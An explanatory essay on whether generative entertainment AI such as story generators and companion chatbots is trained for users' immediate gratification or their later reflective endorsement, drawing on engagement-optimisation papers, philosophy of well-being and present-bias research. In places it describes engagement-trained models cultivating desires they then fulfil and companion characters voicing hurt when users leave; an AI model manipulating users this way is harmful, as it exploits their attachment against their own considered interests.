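# Immediate gratification and reflective endorsement as targets for generative entertainment AI

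## Two things an entertainment model can be built to maximise

Generative entertainment AI is software that produces games, stories, erotica and companion characters on request. Most of it runs on large language models, which write text a piece at a time and which developers can train to favour certain kinds of output. For entertainment, the choice is largely between what the user enjoys now and what the user is glad of later.

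An adult is reading a serial story on a phone at midnight. An AI character narrates the story and plays the heroine's brother. The reader types what the heroine does, and another chapter is always available. As the current chapter nears its end, the model can close it on a cliffhanger (a voice behind the cellar door, and the brother's candle goes out) or at a calm point (they bolt the door, eat something and go to bed). Both endings are competent, but the cliffhanger makes the reader more likely to ask for another chapter tonight.

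A developer who targets immediate gratification optimises content for pleasure, ratings or continued use during or just after a session. For the reader, this means what they feel and do at five past midnight. A developer who targets reflective endorsement wants the user to judge later, after reflection and with relevant information, that the experience was worth having. The reader might make that judgement on Saturday afternoon, knowing how the plot turned out and how much sleep they lost. Philosophers disagree about what gives such a judgement its authority, but this working definition is enough to show where the two targets agree and where they differ.

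The chapter that does best on one target usually does best on the other. A dull chapter fails on both. A good cliffhanger can succeed on both if the reader puts the phone down and spends the next day happily wondering what happens next. Even reading until two in the morning can succeed on both, because some people look back on such a night with pleasure. Maximising reflective endorsement therefore doesn't mean favouring restraint or literature meant to improve the reader.

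Immediate gratification and reflective endorsement diverge when a reader carries on until two in the morning, taps the thumbs up, and on Saturday wishes the story had offered a place to stop. They can also diverge when a reader gives a poor rating to a chapter in which the brother dies, but a month later values it more than any other. How often either happens is an empirical question, and a developer who records only reactions from that night can't answer it.

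### What a developer can record

Server logs don't record pleasure or endorsement, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. The available proxies differ mainly in when they are measured.

Engagement is observed use, such as session length, messages sent or return visits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives exact definitions of two measures from the chatbot app Chai. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session. Day-30 retention is the share of users who return on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The paper assumes that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often. That is reasonable, but people also return out of habit. In its discussion of design, *Living with AI Companions*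 (2026) warns that time spent and frequency of use may indicate a successful product without capturing the human company that the use displaces.

An instant rating is a judgement given during or right after a session. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, so there was little room to tell a good reply from a very good one. The wording of a rating scale also matters. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a paper on story generation, includes a five-point engagement scale that runs from bored and glad the story was over to so engaged that the reader wished for a sequel. The scale has no obvious place for a reader who thought the story ended exactly where it should and wanted no more.

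To get a delayed rating, the developer asks users to judge the same session hours, days or months later. This rating is closer to reflective endorsement, but it is still a proxy because people forget and many never answer.

### How a generator acquires a target

A language model acquires either target in stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes all the stages for the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where the declared goal is engagement.

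A developer first pretrains a model, adjusting it until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. Meta began from Llama 3.1, which it had already pretrained. A pretrained model has been trained on thousands of cliffhangers and thousands of quiet endings, and can write either.

The next signal is human comparison. Trained annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and they rank the replies by how engaging they are. These rankings were Meta's main training signal. In the midnight case, the judgement that counts most would therefore come from someone who is not following the story and does not lose sleep by continuing it.

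Nobody can hire enough annotators to judge every reply, so the developer trains a reward model on their choices. This second model gives each reply a score, r. Meta used a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices. If annotators pick the cliffhanger in 73 of 100 comparisons, its score ends up about one point higher than the alternative's.

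Reinforcement learning then changes the generator itself. The chat model writes several replies to the same partial conversation, the reward model scores them, and an update makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty, with strength usually written β, keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of this step, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(score gap / β). Suppose, for illustration, that the model began by writing each ending half the time, β is 0.25, and the cliffhanger scores one point higher. Training multiplies the odds of the cliffhanger by about 55, so the model now writes it 98% of the time, although annotators preferred it in only 73% of comparisons.

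All of this is short-term. Meta's team held the earlier conversation fixed and optimised only the final reply. They also built a separate set of training examples by generating many replies and keeping the best, which they chose partly by predicting whether real users would continue the conversation within ten minutes (engagement) and whether they would give a thumbs up (an instant rating).

In the final stage, product testing, Meta randomly gave some users the new model and others the current one, typically 10% of traffic each, and compared the two groups over seven days. "Breadth" was the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged, and "depth" was the average amount of use among those who did. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Meta also used conversations from each release in the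 next round of training, so the tests helped to shape the model as well as evaluate it. Meta did not measure anyone's response over more than a week.

Some of what the process produced is clearly good for users. Between versions 2 and 8, the rate at which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Users would want characters to stay in character both in the moment and on reflection. But engagement training doesn't account for all of the improvement, because annotators also marked and rewrote replies that broke the instructions.

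The choice of proxy matters even among measures of engagement. Chai used a simpler method than Meta. Its chatbot drafted several replies, four in the standard set-up, and the app showed the user the one with the highest reward score. In a thirty-day test by Irvine and colleagues, a reward model trained to predict whether the user would carry on talking lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. A model trained to predict whether the user would accept a reply, instead of pressing the button for a new one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%.

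If a developer replaced the annotators' ranking with Saturday's judgement, the same steps would push the model towards that instead. The obstacle is largely practical, as *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains. Comparisons within one session are cheap and plentiful, while later outcomes such as regret require follow-up, arrive sparsely, and are hard to trace back to one reply among hundreds. The paper calls for at least one opt-in mode that developers optimise for long-term wellbeing. It is about life advice and emotional support, where a user may need to hear something unwelcome. That part of the argument applies only weakly to entertainment, because somebody who asks for a ghost story mostly needs a ghost story, but the practical obstacle applies in full.

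### What generation adds to older media

Serial novelists wrote cliffhangers long before computers, and digital publishers have tracked readers for years. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) points out that Wattpad and Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing collect detailed data on reading and sometimes pay writers by the page read. But a human author still needed time to write the next instalment, and wrote it for a whole readership.

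A generator can write a story for one person that no publisher would commission. Gupta and colleagues studied conversations that users of a free ChatGPT interface had agreed to make public. One user returned over hours and days, in more than 30 similar conversations, to a time-travel romance about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, changing small details such as a scarf or a school.

The model also responds during the session. If the reader's messages grow short, it can introduce the voice behind the door sooner. Not having to wait appeals strongly to readers. One fanfiction author, who had published a chapter every two weeks for years, found that a devoted reader was giving each chapter to ChatGPT to generate a version of the next.

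A generative model can also keep producing stories indefinitely. Gupta and colleagues describe "infinite story demanders", who repeatedly ask for variations on one story, sometimes for months. Some of these users may be dissatisfied with what they get, but Gupta and colleagues argue that in many cases the pleasure lies in the variations themselves. Such a user counts as a success if the target is immediate gratification. Usage logs cannot establish whether these users would endorse those months on reflection, and it would be a mistake to assume that they would not.

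The software differs most from a book in that it can play someone who cares about the reader. The brother in the story might remember that the reader had a bad week, and might sound hurt when they say goodnight. A novel can make the reader curious with a cliffhanger, but it can't make them feel responsible for a character's hurt, as the brother does. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, attributes attachment to tailored replies, memory across conversations and an apparent personality. It advises designers to let conversations end naturally and to keep the character from expressing jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

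### The four forms, and how many people use them

In a generated game, the model produces the world as the player acts in it. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure from Latitude, for example, the player types any action and a language model writes the consequences. Generated fiction ranges from long role-play to Google's Gemini Storybook, which makes ten-page illustrated books from a prompt. Erotica is often the same kind of fiction with explicit content, but it also has its own market. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, puts the revenue of 214 romantic and adult companion apps at $162.8 million for the first half of 2026. Companion apps of every kind took in $82 million in the first half of 2025.

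A companion chatbot is an AI character built for a continuing personal relationship with the user. Character.AI, where users make the characters, had more than 20 million monthly users in May 2026. Under New York law, a system counts as a companion if it remembers the user across sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The midnight narrator could meet all three conditions while remaining a work of fiction, so the four forms overlap. Rijo reports that fewer than 5% of companion chatbot users pay for a subscription. Most companies therefore look to advertising, which gives them a direct interest in how many hours people spend with the chatbots.

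The best public figures on fiction and erotica are old, covering conversations from 2023 and 2024. Gupta and colleagues classed 34% of 573,453 English-language conversations as requests for fiction, and 27% of those requests as sexually explicit. But 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user cuts fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. A developer who trained a model on such logs without correcting for this would mostly be fitting it to the tastes of that 2%.

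Figures for AI companions are newer, but they cover only young people and cannot be generalised to all adults. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar figure of more than a third among adolescents and young adults in 11 countries (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

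In most countries Gallup surveyed, young people most often rated their relationship with an AI companion as medium quality, though almost half of Australians with AI friends called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether the AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

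## What it means to endorse entertainment on reflection

Usage figures and survey answers about loneliness don't show whether an evening with an AI character was worthwhile. Philosophers have proposed several ways to answer such questions, which lead to different conclusions about a user who kept going until two in the morning.

### What the main accounts imply about the midnight chapter

One account starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) calls a desire to do something, such as read the next chapter, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order one, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his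 addicted patients' craving for a drug but doesn't want to take it.

Readers of serial fiction are often in the doctor's position. Someone who opens a ghost story at bedtime wants to be desperate to know what is behind the cellar door, since that is most of the fun, but they may not want that desperation to keep them up reading. A cliffhanger can therefore give readers the desire they hoped for and then lead them to act against their second-order volition.

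Frankfurt contrasts an unwilling addict, who wants to resist his craving, with a willing addict, who is delighted by it. He also describes a "wanton", who has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. Similarly, some readers hate that they can't stop, some enjoy being the sort of person who stays up late with a book, and some have never thought about it. Frankfurt's account gives no verdict on the last group, because they have no second-order volition (a desire about which desire to act on) for the late night to satisfy or violate. His subject was also freedom and responsibility, and an unwilling reader may have acted unfreely and still had a very good night. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt moved only later from people's ownership of their desires towards an ideal of psychic health.

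Informed-desire accounts are based on what people would want if they knew more. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. For the desire to read on, those facts would include the half-past-six alarm and how the last few late nights felt the next day. If the reader pictures all that and still wants to read the chapter, the desire is rational in Brandt's sense.

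Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks a less direct question. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and situation and reasons without error. What is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. In this case, he would want himself to want clear fluids.

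The detour matters a good deal for fiction. A fully informed reader already knows what is behind the cellar door and has no wish to turn the page to find out, so suspense would always fail a test based on what such a reader wants for themselves. But Reader-Plus can still want the ordinary reader to be in suspense. Reader-Plus also knows things the ordinary reader can't know at midnight, such as how tomorrow will go and whether the rest of the story will be satisfying. A model that writes one chapter at a time may have put a voice behind the door with no explanation for it. If the explanation turns out to be good and tomorrow is a day off, Reader-Plus would probably want the reader to keep going.

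For a hedonist, the reader's approval doesn't matter in itself. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) defines hedonistic theories as those on which the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. Two happy hours of reading count in full, even if the reader soon forgets the chapter. Later regret counts too, but only as an unpleasant feeling, and a brief pang is minor compared with two hours of delight. This is the best philosophical case for plain enjoyment, and a developer who asks only for later judgements is liable to miss it.

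But hedonists would not be content with the immediate gratification target, because they also count the tired morning, the bad mood at work and any pleasure the reader missed by staying up.

Parfit doubts that pleasures share a single quality, since satisfying a thirst feels nothing like reading a tragedy. He suggests that what they have in common is that people want them while having them. On this view, which he calls "preference-hedonism", the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. His example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A reader who wouldn't trade the grim chapter in which the brother dies for a jollier one makes a similar choice on a smaller scale. This form of hedonism comes close to endorsement, but the preference is about how the experience feels, not whether the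 story's hints were honest.

The accounts disagree most clearly when we compare different readers. One reader loves the night of reading and sleeps in afterward, but is ashamed of enjoying such stories and wishes they had resisted the desire to read them. The night fails by Frankfurt's standard and passes by the hedonist's, while Brandt would count the shame only if it survived a look at the facts. Another reader is proud of being a night owl and doesn't know that lack of sleep is making them miserable at work. This night passes by Frankfurt's standard, but Reader-Plus and the hedonist would both object to it.

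### Adding up desires

Parfit also has an argument that bears on engagement. Some theories measure how well a life goes by adding up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength. He imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have plenty. Neither the injection nor its after-effects are pleasant or painful. The injection makes your life go better according to these theories, because you now fulfil a very strong desire every day. Almost nobody would agree to it. Parfit concludes that a plausible theory should look at "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, such as your preference not to become an addict and, later, to stop being one.

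A developer who counts requests for another chapter is adding up fulfilled desires in much the same way, and the model helps create the desires it then fulfils. The parallel is imperfect because Parfit stipulates that the drug gives no pleasure, whereas a good chapter gives plenty. His argument applies only to the extent that readers' desire for the next chapter exceeds what they get out of reading it.

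Parfit shows why we can't simply ignore every desire that a person would rather not have. Somebody in great pain strongly desires to be out of that state and would prefer not to have this desire. If such desires didn't count, the pain couldn't be bad for them.

### Enjoyment is not a failure of self-control

These arguments do not by themselves show that the late night was a lapse or that an early one would have been an achievement. In *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh found that consumer researchers had drawn the same kind of conclusion about food. In 279 of the 291 experiments they reviewed, the researchers treated choosing tasty food as a failure of self-control, choosing healthy food as a success, or both. Vosgerau and colleagues propose instead that people fail at self-control when they violate a more important long-term goal and expect, as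 they choose, to regret it.

Vosgerau and colleagues tested the idea on 805 people, who read about a Mr A choosing dessert. Among those who answered yes or no, 9.0% thought he would see eating chocolate cake as a failure when he wasn't watching his calories and was sure he wouldn't regret it, compared with 81.7% when he was trying to cut down and expected regret. For fruit salad, the figure was 8.4%, compared with 62.0% in a version where he had chronic heartburn and his doctor had warned him about acidic food. Vosgerau and colleagues acknowledge that these stories may have left participants little choice in how to answer, and they base their argument on theory.

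Their experiment with real choices is more telling, and it happens to concern entertainment. At a Korean university, 93 students could take either a cheap pen or a cinema voucher that was valid on one Saturday only. For some students that Saturday fell just before exam week, and for the rest just after it. Before choosing, students rated how much they would regret taking the voucher on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 before exams and 3.18 after them. Even so, 26 of the 49 students offered the earlier date took the voucher, compared with 36 of 44 offered the later one. The choice of film was the same in both cases. What had changed was its relation to something the students cared about more. (These are group averages, so they can't identify which of the 26 acted against their own goals.)

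Reading at 1.50 a.m. may be a lapse for someone with an exam in the morning, but not for someone who has been looking forward to it all week. Regret doesn't always indicate a lapse, either. Vosgerau and colleagues describe someone who tries a new gelato flavour, dislikes it and wishes they had stuck with pistachio. Similarly, a reader might try horror and wish they had asked for another romance. A developer who trained the model to avoid all such regrets would get very cautious stories.

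People also regret having enjoyed themselves too little. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 people in an airport and a park to recall a choice between work and pleasure. Among those who had chosen work, regret averaged 2.0 out of 7 if the choice was a week old and 3.4 if it was at least five years old. Among those who had chosen pleasure, it fell from 2.2 to 1.4. People felt less guilt about the older choices and a stronger sense of having missed out.

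Keinan and Kivetz found the same pattern in students' feelings about their winter holidays. Students looking back on the previous week's break mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those looking back on the previous year's break mostly wished they had travelled, spent and enjoyed themselves more. The latter wish was even stronger among 24 alumni recalling their student holidays 40 years later.

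The samples are small, and people asked to recall a choice from five years ago tend to pick a memorable one. Keinan and Kivetz also make an exception for indulgences with severe consequences, such as lifelong smoking. It is unclear how far the finding applies to generated stories, because they attribute part of the growing regret to missing unique opportunities, and a generated story is available every night. Participants did predict growing regret over refusing a slice of chocolate cake, which is also easy to come by, but they were guessing at an imaginary person's feelings. A developer can safely conclude that a reader who closes the app at midnight out of duty may not be grateful later, and that whether the reader is grateful can depend on how much later someone asks.

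### Four questions a developer could ask

"Would you endorse this?" can mean at least four things. A developer could ask for a plan before the session, or for a judgement afterwards. They could ask for a judgement after the user has had time to deliberate with the relevant information. They could also ask the user to compare life with the product and life without it. The reader might answer all of these honestly and still give no consistent verdict:

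| When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten o'clock that night | How much do you want to read? | One chapter, then sleep. |
| Saturday | Are you glad you read until two? | Yes, it was a lovely night. |
| End of the month, with the reading history and an hour to think | Was that night worth having? | No. The voice in the cellar never led anywhere, and it was one of eleven late nights. |
| The same day | Would the month have been better without the app? | No. I used to watch videos until two, and I liked them less. |

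A developer's choice between these questions partly determines the result. The cliffhanger did harm if the developer judges it against the plan, but the model should write more cliffhangers if the developer goes by the answer given on Saturday.

Each question also has its own weakness. At ten o'clock the reader doesn't know how good the chapter will be, and it is sensible to drop a plan because a story turns out to be wonderful. By Saturday they may have rationalised what they did that night. Vosgerau and colleagues rely on the regret people expect as they choose, partly because people may later rationalise their choice, change their goals, or not yet have met the consequences. Their criterion also has a gap, because the reader could not have expected to regret a mystery they had no reason to think was empty.

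We need to compare life with the product to life without it because people are glad of most of their evenings. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and staying at home with *King Lear*, when he would never regret either choice. If not regretting a choice showed that it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. So a developer who reports that 90% of users are glad of their sessions has not shown that the product improved anyone's evenings. But the reader lived through only one version of the month and has to guess at the other. Developers can estimate the difference for groups by comparing people who have the product with similar people who don't, but this won't show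 how much difference it made to one reader.

### Objections to trusting the considered judgement

A reader's preference on Saturday doesn't automatically override the one they had at midnight. Vosgerau and colleagues list several rival views about which of a person's conflicting selves is authentic. For Bentham it would be the self that maximises total pleasure. For Robert Nozick the true preference is the one the person holds most of the time, and for Jon Elster it belongs to the self that can act strategically, for instance by committing the other in advance. By Nozick's test, the reader's true preference is to be asleep by half past twelve if they want that all day and waver only for two hours. By Elster's, it belongs to the self that sets a timer at ten. Bentham's view could support either the self that wants to sleep or the one that wants to stay up.

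A defender of reflective endorsement doesn't have to side with either the reader at midnight or the same reader on Saturday. The considered judgement deserves weight because the reader has by then seen the consequences and can weigh the pleasure against them. Coming later isn't enough, since a reader who is merely grumpy on Saturday knows no more than they did at midnight. A considered judgement is good evidence about the night, but it can still be wrong.

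A harder objection to answer is that reflection is only another mood. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* describes a version that the philosopher Gary Watson raised against Frankfurt. If a desire needs approval from a higher one, it is unclear why the higher desire represents the person or why the series should stop there. Frankfurt had appealed to a "decisive commitment", but he later conceded that this idea was "terribly obscure". Railton raises a related problem for measurement, since reflecting on one's preferences tends to alter them. Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia* provides commercial evidence of this from two field experiments, in which prompting people to think about regret in the distant future led them to buy more pleasurable products and to spend more. A company could ask users about later regret as a sales technique.

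A developer can check whether a user's judgement is just a mood by asking more than once. If the answer stays the same after a good night's sleep, after a bad week and when the question is worded differently, it is more than a mood. If the answer keeps changing, the user has no settled view, and the developer should record that. Repeating the question won't remove a bias that is present every time, such as guilt about erotica or snobbery about genre fiction.

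Habit can also produce endorsement. After six months with the brother, a reader may come to see staying up with him as part of who they are, much as Frankfurt's willing addict welcomes the craving. The Pomona College notes raise the question of whether it matters how a person's desires and second-order volitions came to agree. It surely matters when a company profits from the agreement. Railton warns that culture can instil wants that conflict with people's interests, and a model that changes the preferences its developer uses to judge it would do the same thing faster.

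Still, we shouldn't discount every acquired taste. Railton's Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up when he is ill and feels better, and over several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill. He never works out why, but his new preference is sound because it formed in response to how the drinks made him feel. We should therefore check whether a reader's liking has had a chance to respond to its effects, including the unwelcome ones. Parfit's addict suggests also asking people for their view before they start and after they have stopped. If only current nightly readers approve of nightly reading, their approval is weak evidence.

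The last objection is that acting on a considered judgement is paternalistic. The reader asked for a gripping chapter and got a calm one because a company decided that it would be better for them. Vosgerau and colleagues provide much of the support for this objection. By their definition, nobody can attribute a self-control failure to someone else without knowing that person's goals, however unhealthy the behaviour looks. Railton likewise expects people ordinarily to judge their own interests better than third parties do. His theory also strengthens the objection, because nobody can interview Reader-Plus, and a developer who claims to know what Reader-Plus wants may just be stating the company's own view of when readers should go to bed.

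Part of the objection can be answered. Every chapter has to end somehow, and a developer who trains a model to write cliffhangers is also steering the reader. Following goals the reader has stated is also different from imposing the company's idea of a healthy evening. If the chapter ends calmly and the next one is a tap away, the reader loses very little freedom. But if the reader explicitly asks for a cliffhanger and the model withholds it because of a prediction about how they will feel on Saturday, the objection holds. Withholding it would be justified only if the reader had consented beforehand or faced a danger much more serious than a tired morning.

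### A working definition

A user endorses an experience on reflection when they later judge, by their own standards, that it was worth having. They must make this judgment knowing how much sleep they lost, how much time and money they spent, whether the story delivered what it had led them to expect, what the developer trained the model to maximise, and what they would probably have done instead. "It was fun" can be a sufficient reason.

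In practice, reflective endorsement means the user's judgement of the entertainment after deliberation. Developers can check that judgement against the user's plan, their unprompted view afterwards, and a comparison with life without the product. Where these four conflict, a developer should report the conflict, since an average of them would not represent any user's opinion.

The definition leaves open whether endorsement makes an experience good or is only a sign that it was. A hedonist can use it in the second sense. It doesn't specify how long users should wait before judging an experience, although Keinan and Kivetz's results suggest that they can give opposite answers after a week and after a year. It doesn't cover users who never reflect on their entertainment and don't care to. It also leaves open how far a developer may act on an endorsement that a model has predicted but the user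 has never given.

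## Why people choose differently in the moment and in advance

A reader plans at ten o'clock to read one chapter, then asks for another at midnight. This is a preference reversal, in which a person ranks the same two options differently at different times or in different settings. A story that turns out better than expected can explain some reversals, but people also change their ranking when they have learned nothing new.

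### Present bias

The best-known explanation is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now over everything later. Economists most often represent it with the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, set out in this form:

U = u(now) + β × Σ δ^k × u(k periods later)

U is how good a course of action looks to someone at the moment of choosing, u is the pleasure or cost that falls in each period, and Σ means adding up over all the later periods. The discount factor δ (delta) captures ordinary impatience, which grows with the wait. If δ is 0.9 per day, a pleasure tomorrow counts for 90% of its value and a pleasure the day after for 81%. The factor β (beta) shrinks everything that isn't happening now by the same proportion, however far off it is. Someone with a β of 1 has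 no present bias. (This β has nothing to do with the one that sets the penalty in reinforcement learning.)

Suppose reading one more chapter at midnight gives a reader 10 points of pleasure and causes 15 points of tiredness the next day. The reader's β is 0.6 and δ is 1. At ten o'clock, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future, so β shrinks both. The chapter is worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, and the reader decides against it. At midnight, the pleasure is immediate and β shrinks only the tiredness. The chapter is now worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1, so the reader taps for it, even if they know exactly how tired they will feel.

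Ordinary impatience can't produce this pattern. Suppose a reader has no present bias but is so impatient that each day's delay multiplies a value by 0.6. At midnight, the extra chapter is again worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1. A day ahead, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.36 × 15 = +0.6, so this reader plans to stay up and then does, though they may often be tired.

Present bias changes only close decisions. With a β of 0.6, a reader who would gain 10 points now from reading on will abandon a plan to stop if the later loss is between 10 and about 16.7 points. Below that range, they planned to read on anyway, and above it, they stop. A single lapse therefore can't leave the reader much worse off. The harm comes from repeated lapses, and a generator can offer another close decision every fifteen minutes.

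Some economists describe the difference between what a person prefers at ten o'clock and at midnight as a conflict between two selves with different time horizons. Neither that description nor the formula determines which self is right.

### Naive and sophisticated users

The effects of present bias depend a good deal on whether people know they have it. Economists call present-biased people naive if they expect to keep to their plans and sophisticated if they foresee that they won't.

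Suppose the first chapter of the evening gives a reader 2 points and takes nothing away, while the second gives 10 and takes away 15. At ten o'clock, a naive reader expects to stop after the first chapter with a gain of 2, so they open the app, but they end up reading both. A sophisticated reader knows they would read both, values the evening at 2 + 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −1, and doesn't open the app.

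The naive reader ends up tired, and the sophisticated reader misses a chapter that would have done no harm. The sophisticated reader would open the app if it let readers set a firm limit of one chapter. A developer could easily overlook this, because usage logs don't record people who stay away to protect themselves.

Whether self-knowledge helps in practice is less certain. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) cites a 2002 article by Ariely and Wertenbroch, who found that students who set themselves deadlines got higher grades than those who didn't. Those students may simply have been better organised. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) reports that a rerun of Study 2 from the 2002 article, with adult participants, did not reproduce the original results.

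### Films for tonight and films for later

Films are useful for studying reversals because people often choose one well before they watch it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose films to watch immediately or at a later date. The choices included what they call vices, which bring a small reward now and a large drawback later, and virtues, which have a small drawback now and a large reward later. A letter in Crooked Timber's *More on Netflix* (2004) gives *Armageddon* and *The Mask* as examples of vices and *Schindler's List* as a virtue. People favoured the vices more when choosing for immediate viewing.

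Watching *The Mask* seems to have no serious downside, apart from not having watched something better. The experiment also involved people's tendency to prefer a mixture when they pick several things at once, so they could list a serious film for variety, without any far-sighted intention.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same reversal among paying customers. Quickflix, an Australian company, posted DVDs to subscribers, who kept an ordered list of films they wanted. Subscribers could hold three discs at a time for as long as they liked without a late fee. The list showed what they wanted in advance, and the order in which they returned the discs was a fair guide to which films they had chosen to watch first. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

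Milkman and colleagues placed each film on a scale from "want" (mostly short-term value) to "should" (mostly long-term value). They paid 145 Americans to rate a sample of the films, then used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. The film closest to the "should" end was *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning documentary from 1942 about the war in New Guinea.

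Customers held "should" films a little longer. On average, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also tested for reversals, in which a customer rented two films in one order and returned them in the other. Of 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other, about 12% were reversed. A reversal was 1.3 percentage points more likely when the first film was more of a "should" than the second.

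This effect is small. Before any adjustment, the reversal rate was 13.3% when the worthier film came first and 11.3% when it came second, so most reversals had nothing to do with worthiness. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, 55% tended to reverse in the predicted direction, compared with about half expected by chance. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because some customers had already watched the first film before the second arrived and so could not reverse the order.

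The pattern has other possible explanations. Customers might have kept serious films because they liked them more and wanted to watch them again or lend them to friends. Milkman and colleagues think this unlikely, since "should" films were slightly less popular. A stronger explanation is that people are seldom in the mood for a war documentary but like to have one in the house for when they are. In a separate survey of 121 people who had rented DVDs, 31.4% gave this as their reason for returning films out of order. Another 64.5% said that the "want" film had been more appealing when they were choosing what to watch.

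Milkman and colleagues argue against the second explanation by pointing to how customers' behavior changed with experience. The tendency to hold "should" films longer was about 38% smaller for customers whose number of rentals was one standard deviation above average than for the average customer. They reason that experience shouldn't have changed this habit if keeping the films around had been a good idea. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because customers could also have learned to predict when they would want to watch a documentary. Experience had no statistically significant effect on the reversals.

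The customers did not report which films they were glad to have watched. The "should" scores came from other people's ratings. Vosgerau and colleagues criticised food researchers for a similar practice, deciding for themselves that choosing cake was a failure. Someone who orders *Kokoda Frontline* but watches *Alien vs. Predator* has reversed a preference, but may have enjoyed the evening more as a result.

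Quickflix customers in the study stated a preference days before they acted on it, so the company had a record of both. A developer of generated fiction has no such record of advance preferences, because a reader who taps for the next chapter starts it immediately. Unless the developer asks readers beforehand, it learns only what they want in the moment.

### Judgements made while sexually aroused

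In the worked example, the chapter is worth the same 10 points whenever the reader thinks about it, and only the weighting changes. But hunger, tiredness and sexual arousal can change how much people want something, and people who are calm may predict this badly. Psychologists call this mistake a hot-cold empathy gap. It is especially relevant to erotica because a user may choose their settings when calm and write their requests when aroused.

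Ariely and Loewenstein tested the idea on 35 male students at Berkeley, and could compare the answers that 24 of them gave when aroused and when not. The students answered questions on a laptop in private. In the aroused condition, they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75% or higher. Answers ran from 0 (no) to 100 (yes).

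When the men were aroused, their average answer on whether they would enjoy a partner tying them up rose from 63 to 81. Their average answer on whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date had said no rose from 20 to 45. Their average answer on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose history they didn't know fell from 88 to 69. Arousal hardly changed their grasp of the facts. Their average answer on whether a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws early was 92 in both states. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that arousal changed how the men weighed the risks they knew about.

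Twelve of the men answered when calm, then when aroused, then when calm again. Their two sets of calm answers were statistically indistinguishable, so they had not learned from one experience of arousal to allow for its effect on their answers.

This evidence comes from a few young men's answers to hypothetical questions. Arousal may have made them more candid without changing what they would do, although Ariely and Loewenstein doubt this because the effect was about as strong on ordinary questions as on embarrassing ones. The researchers also could not tell whether the answers men gave when aroused predicted behaviour better than the answers they gave when not aroused.

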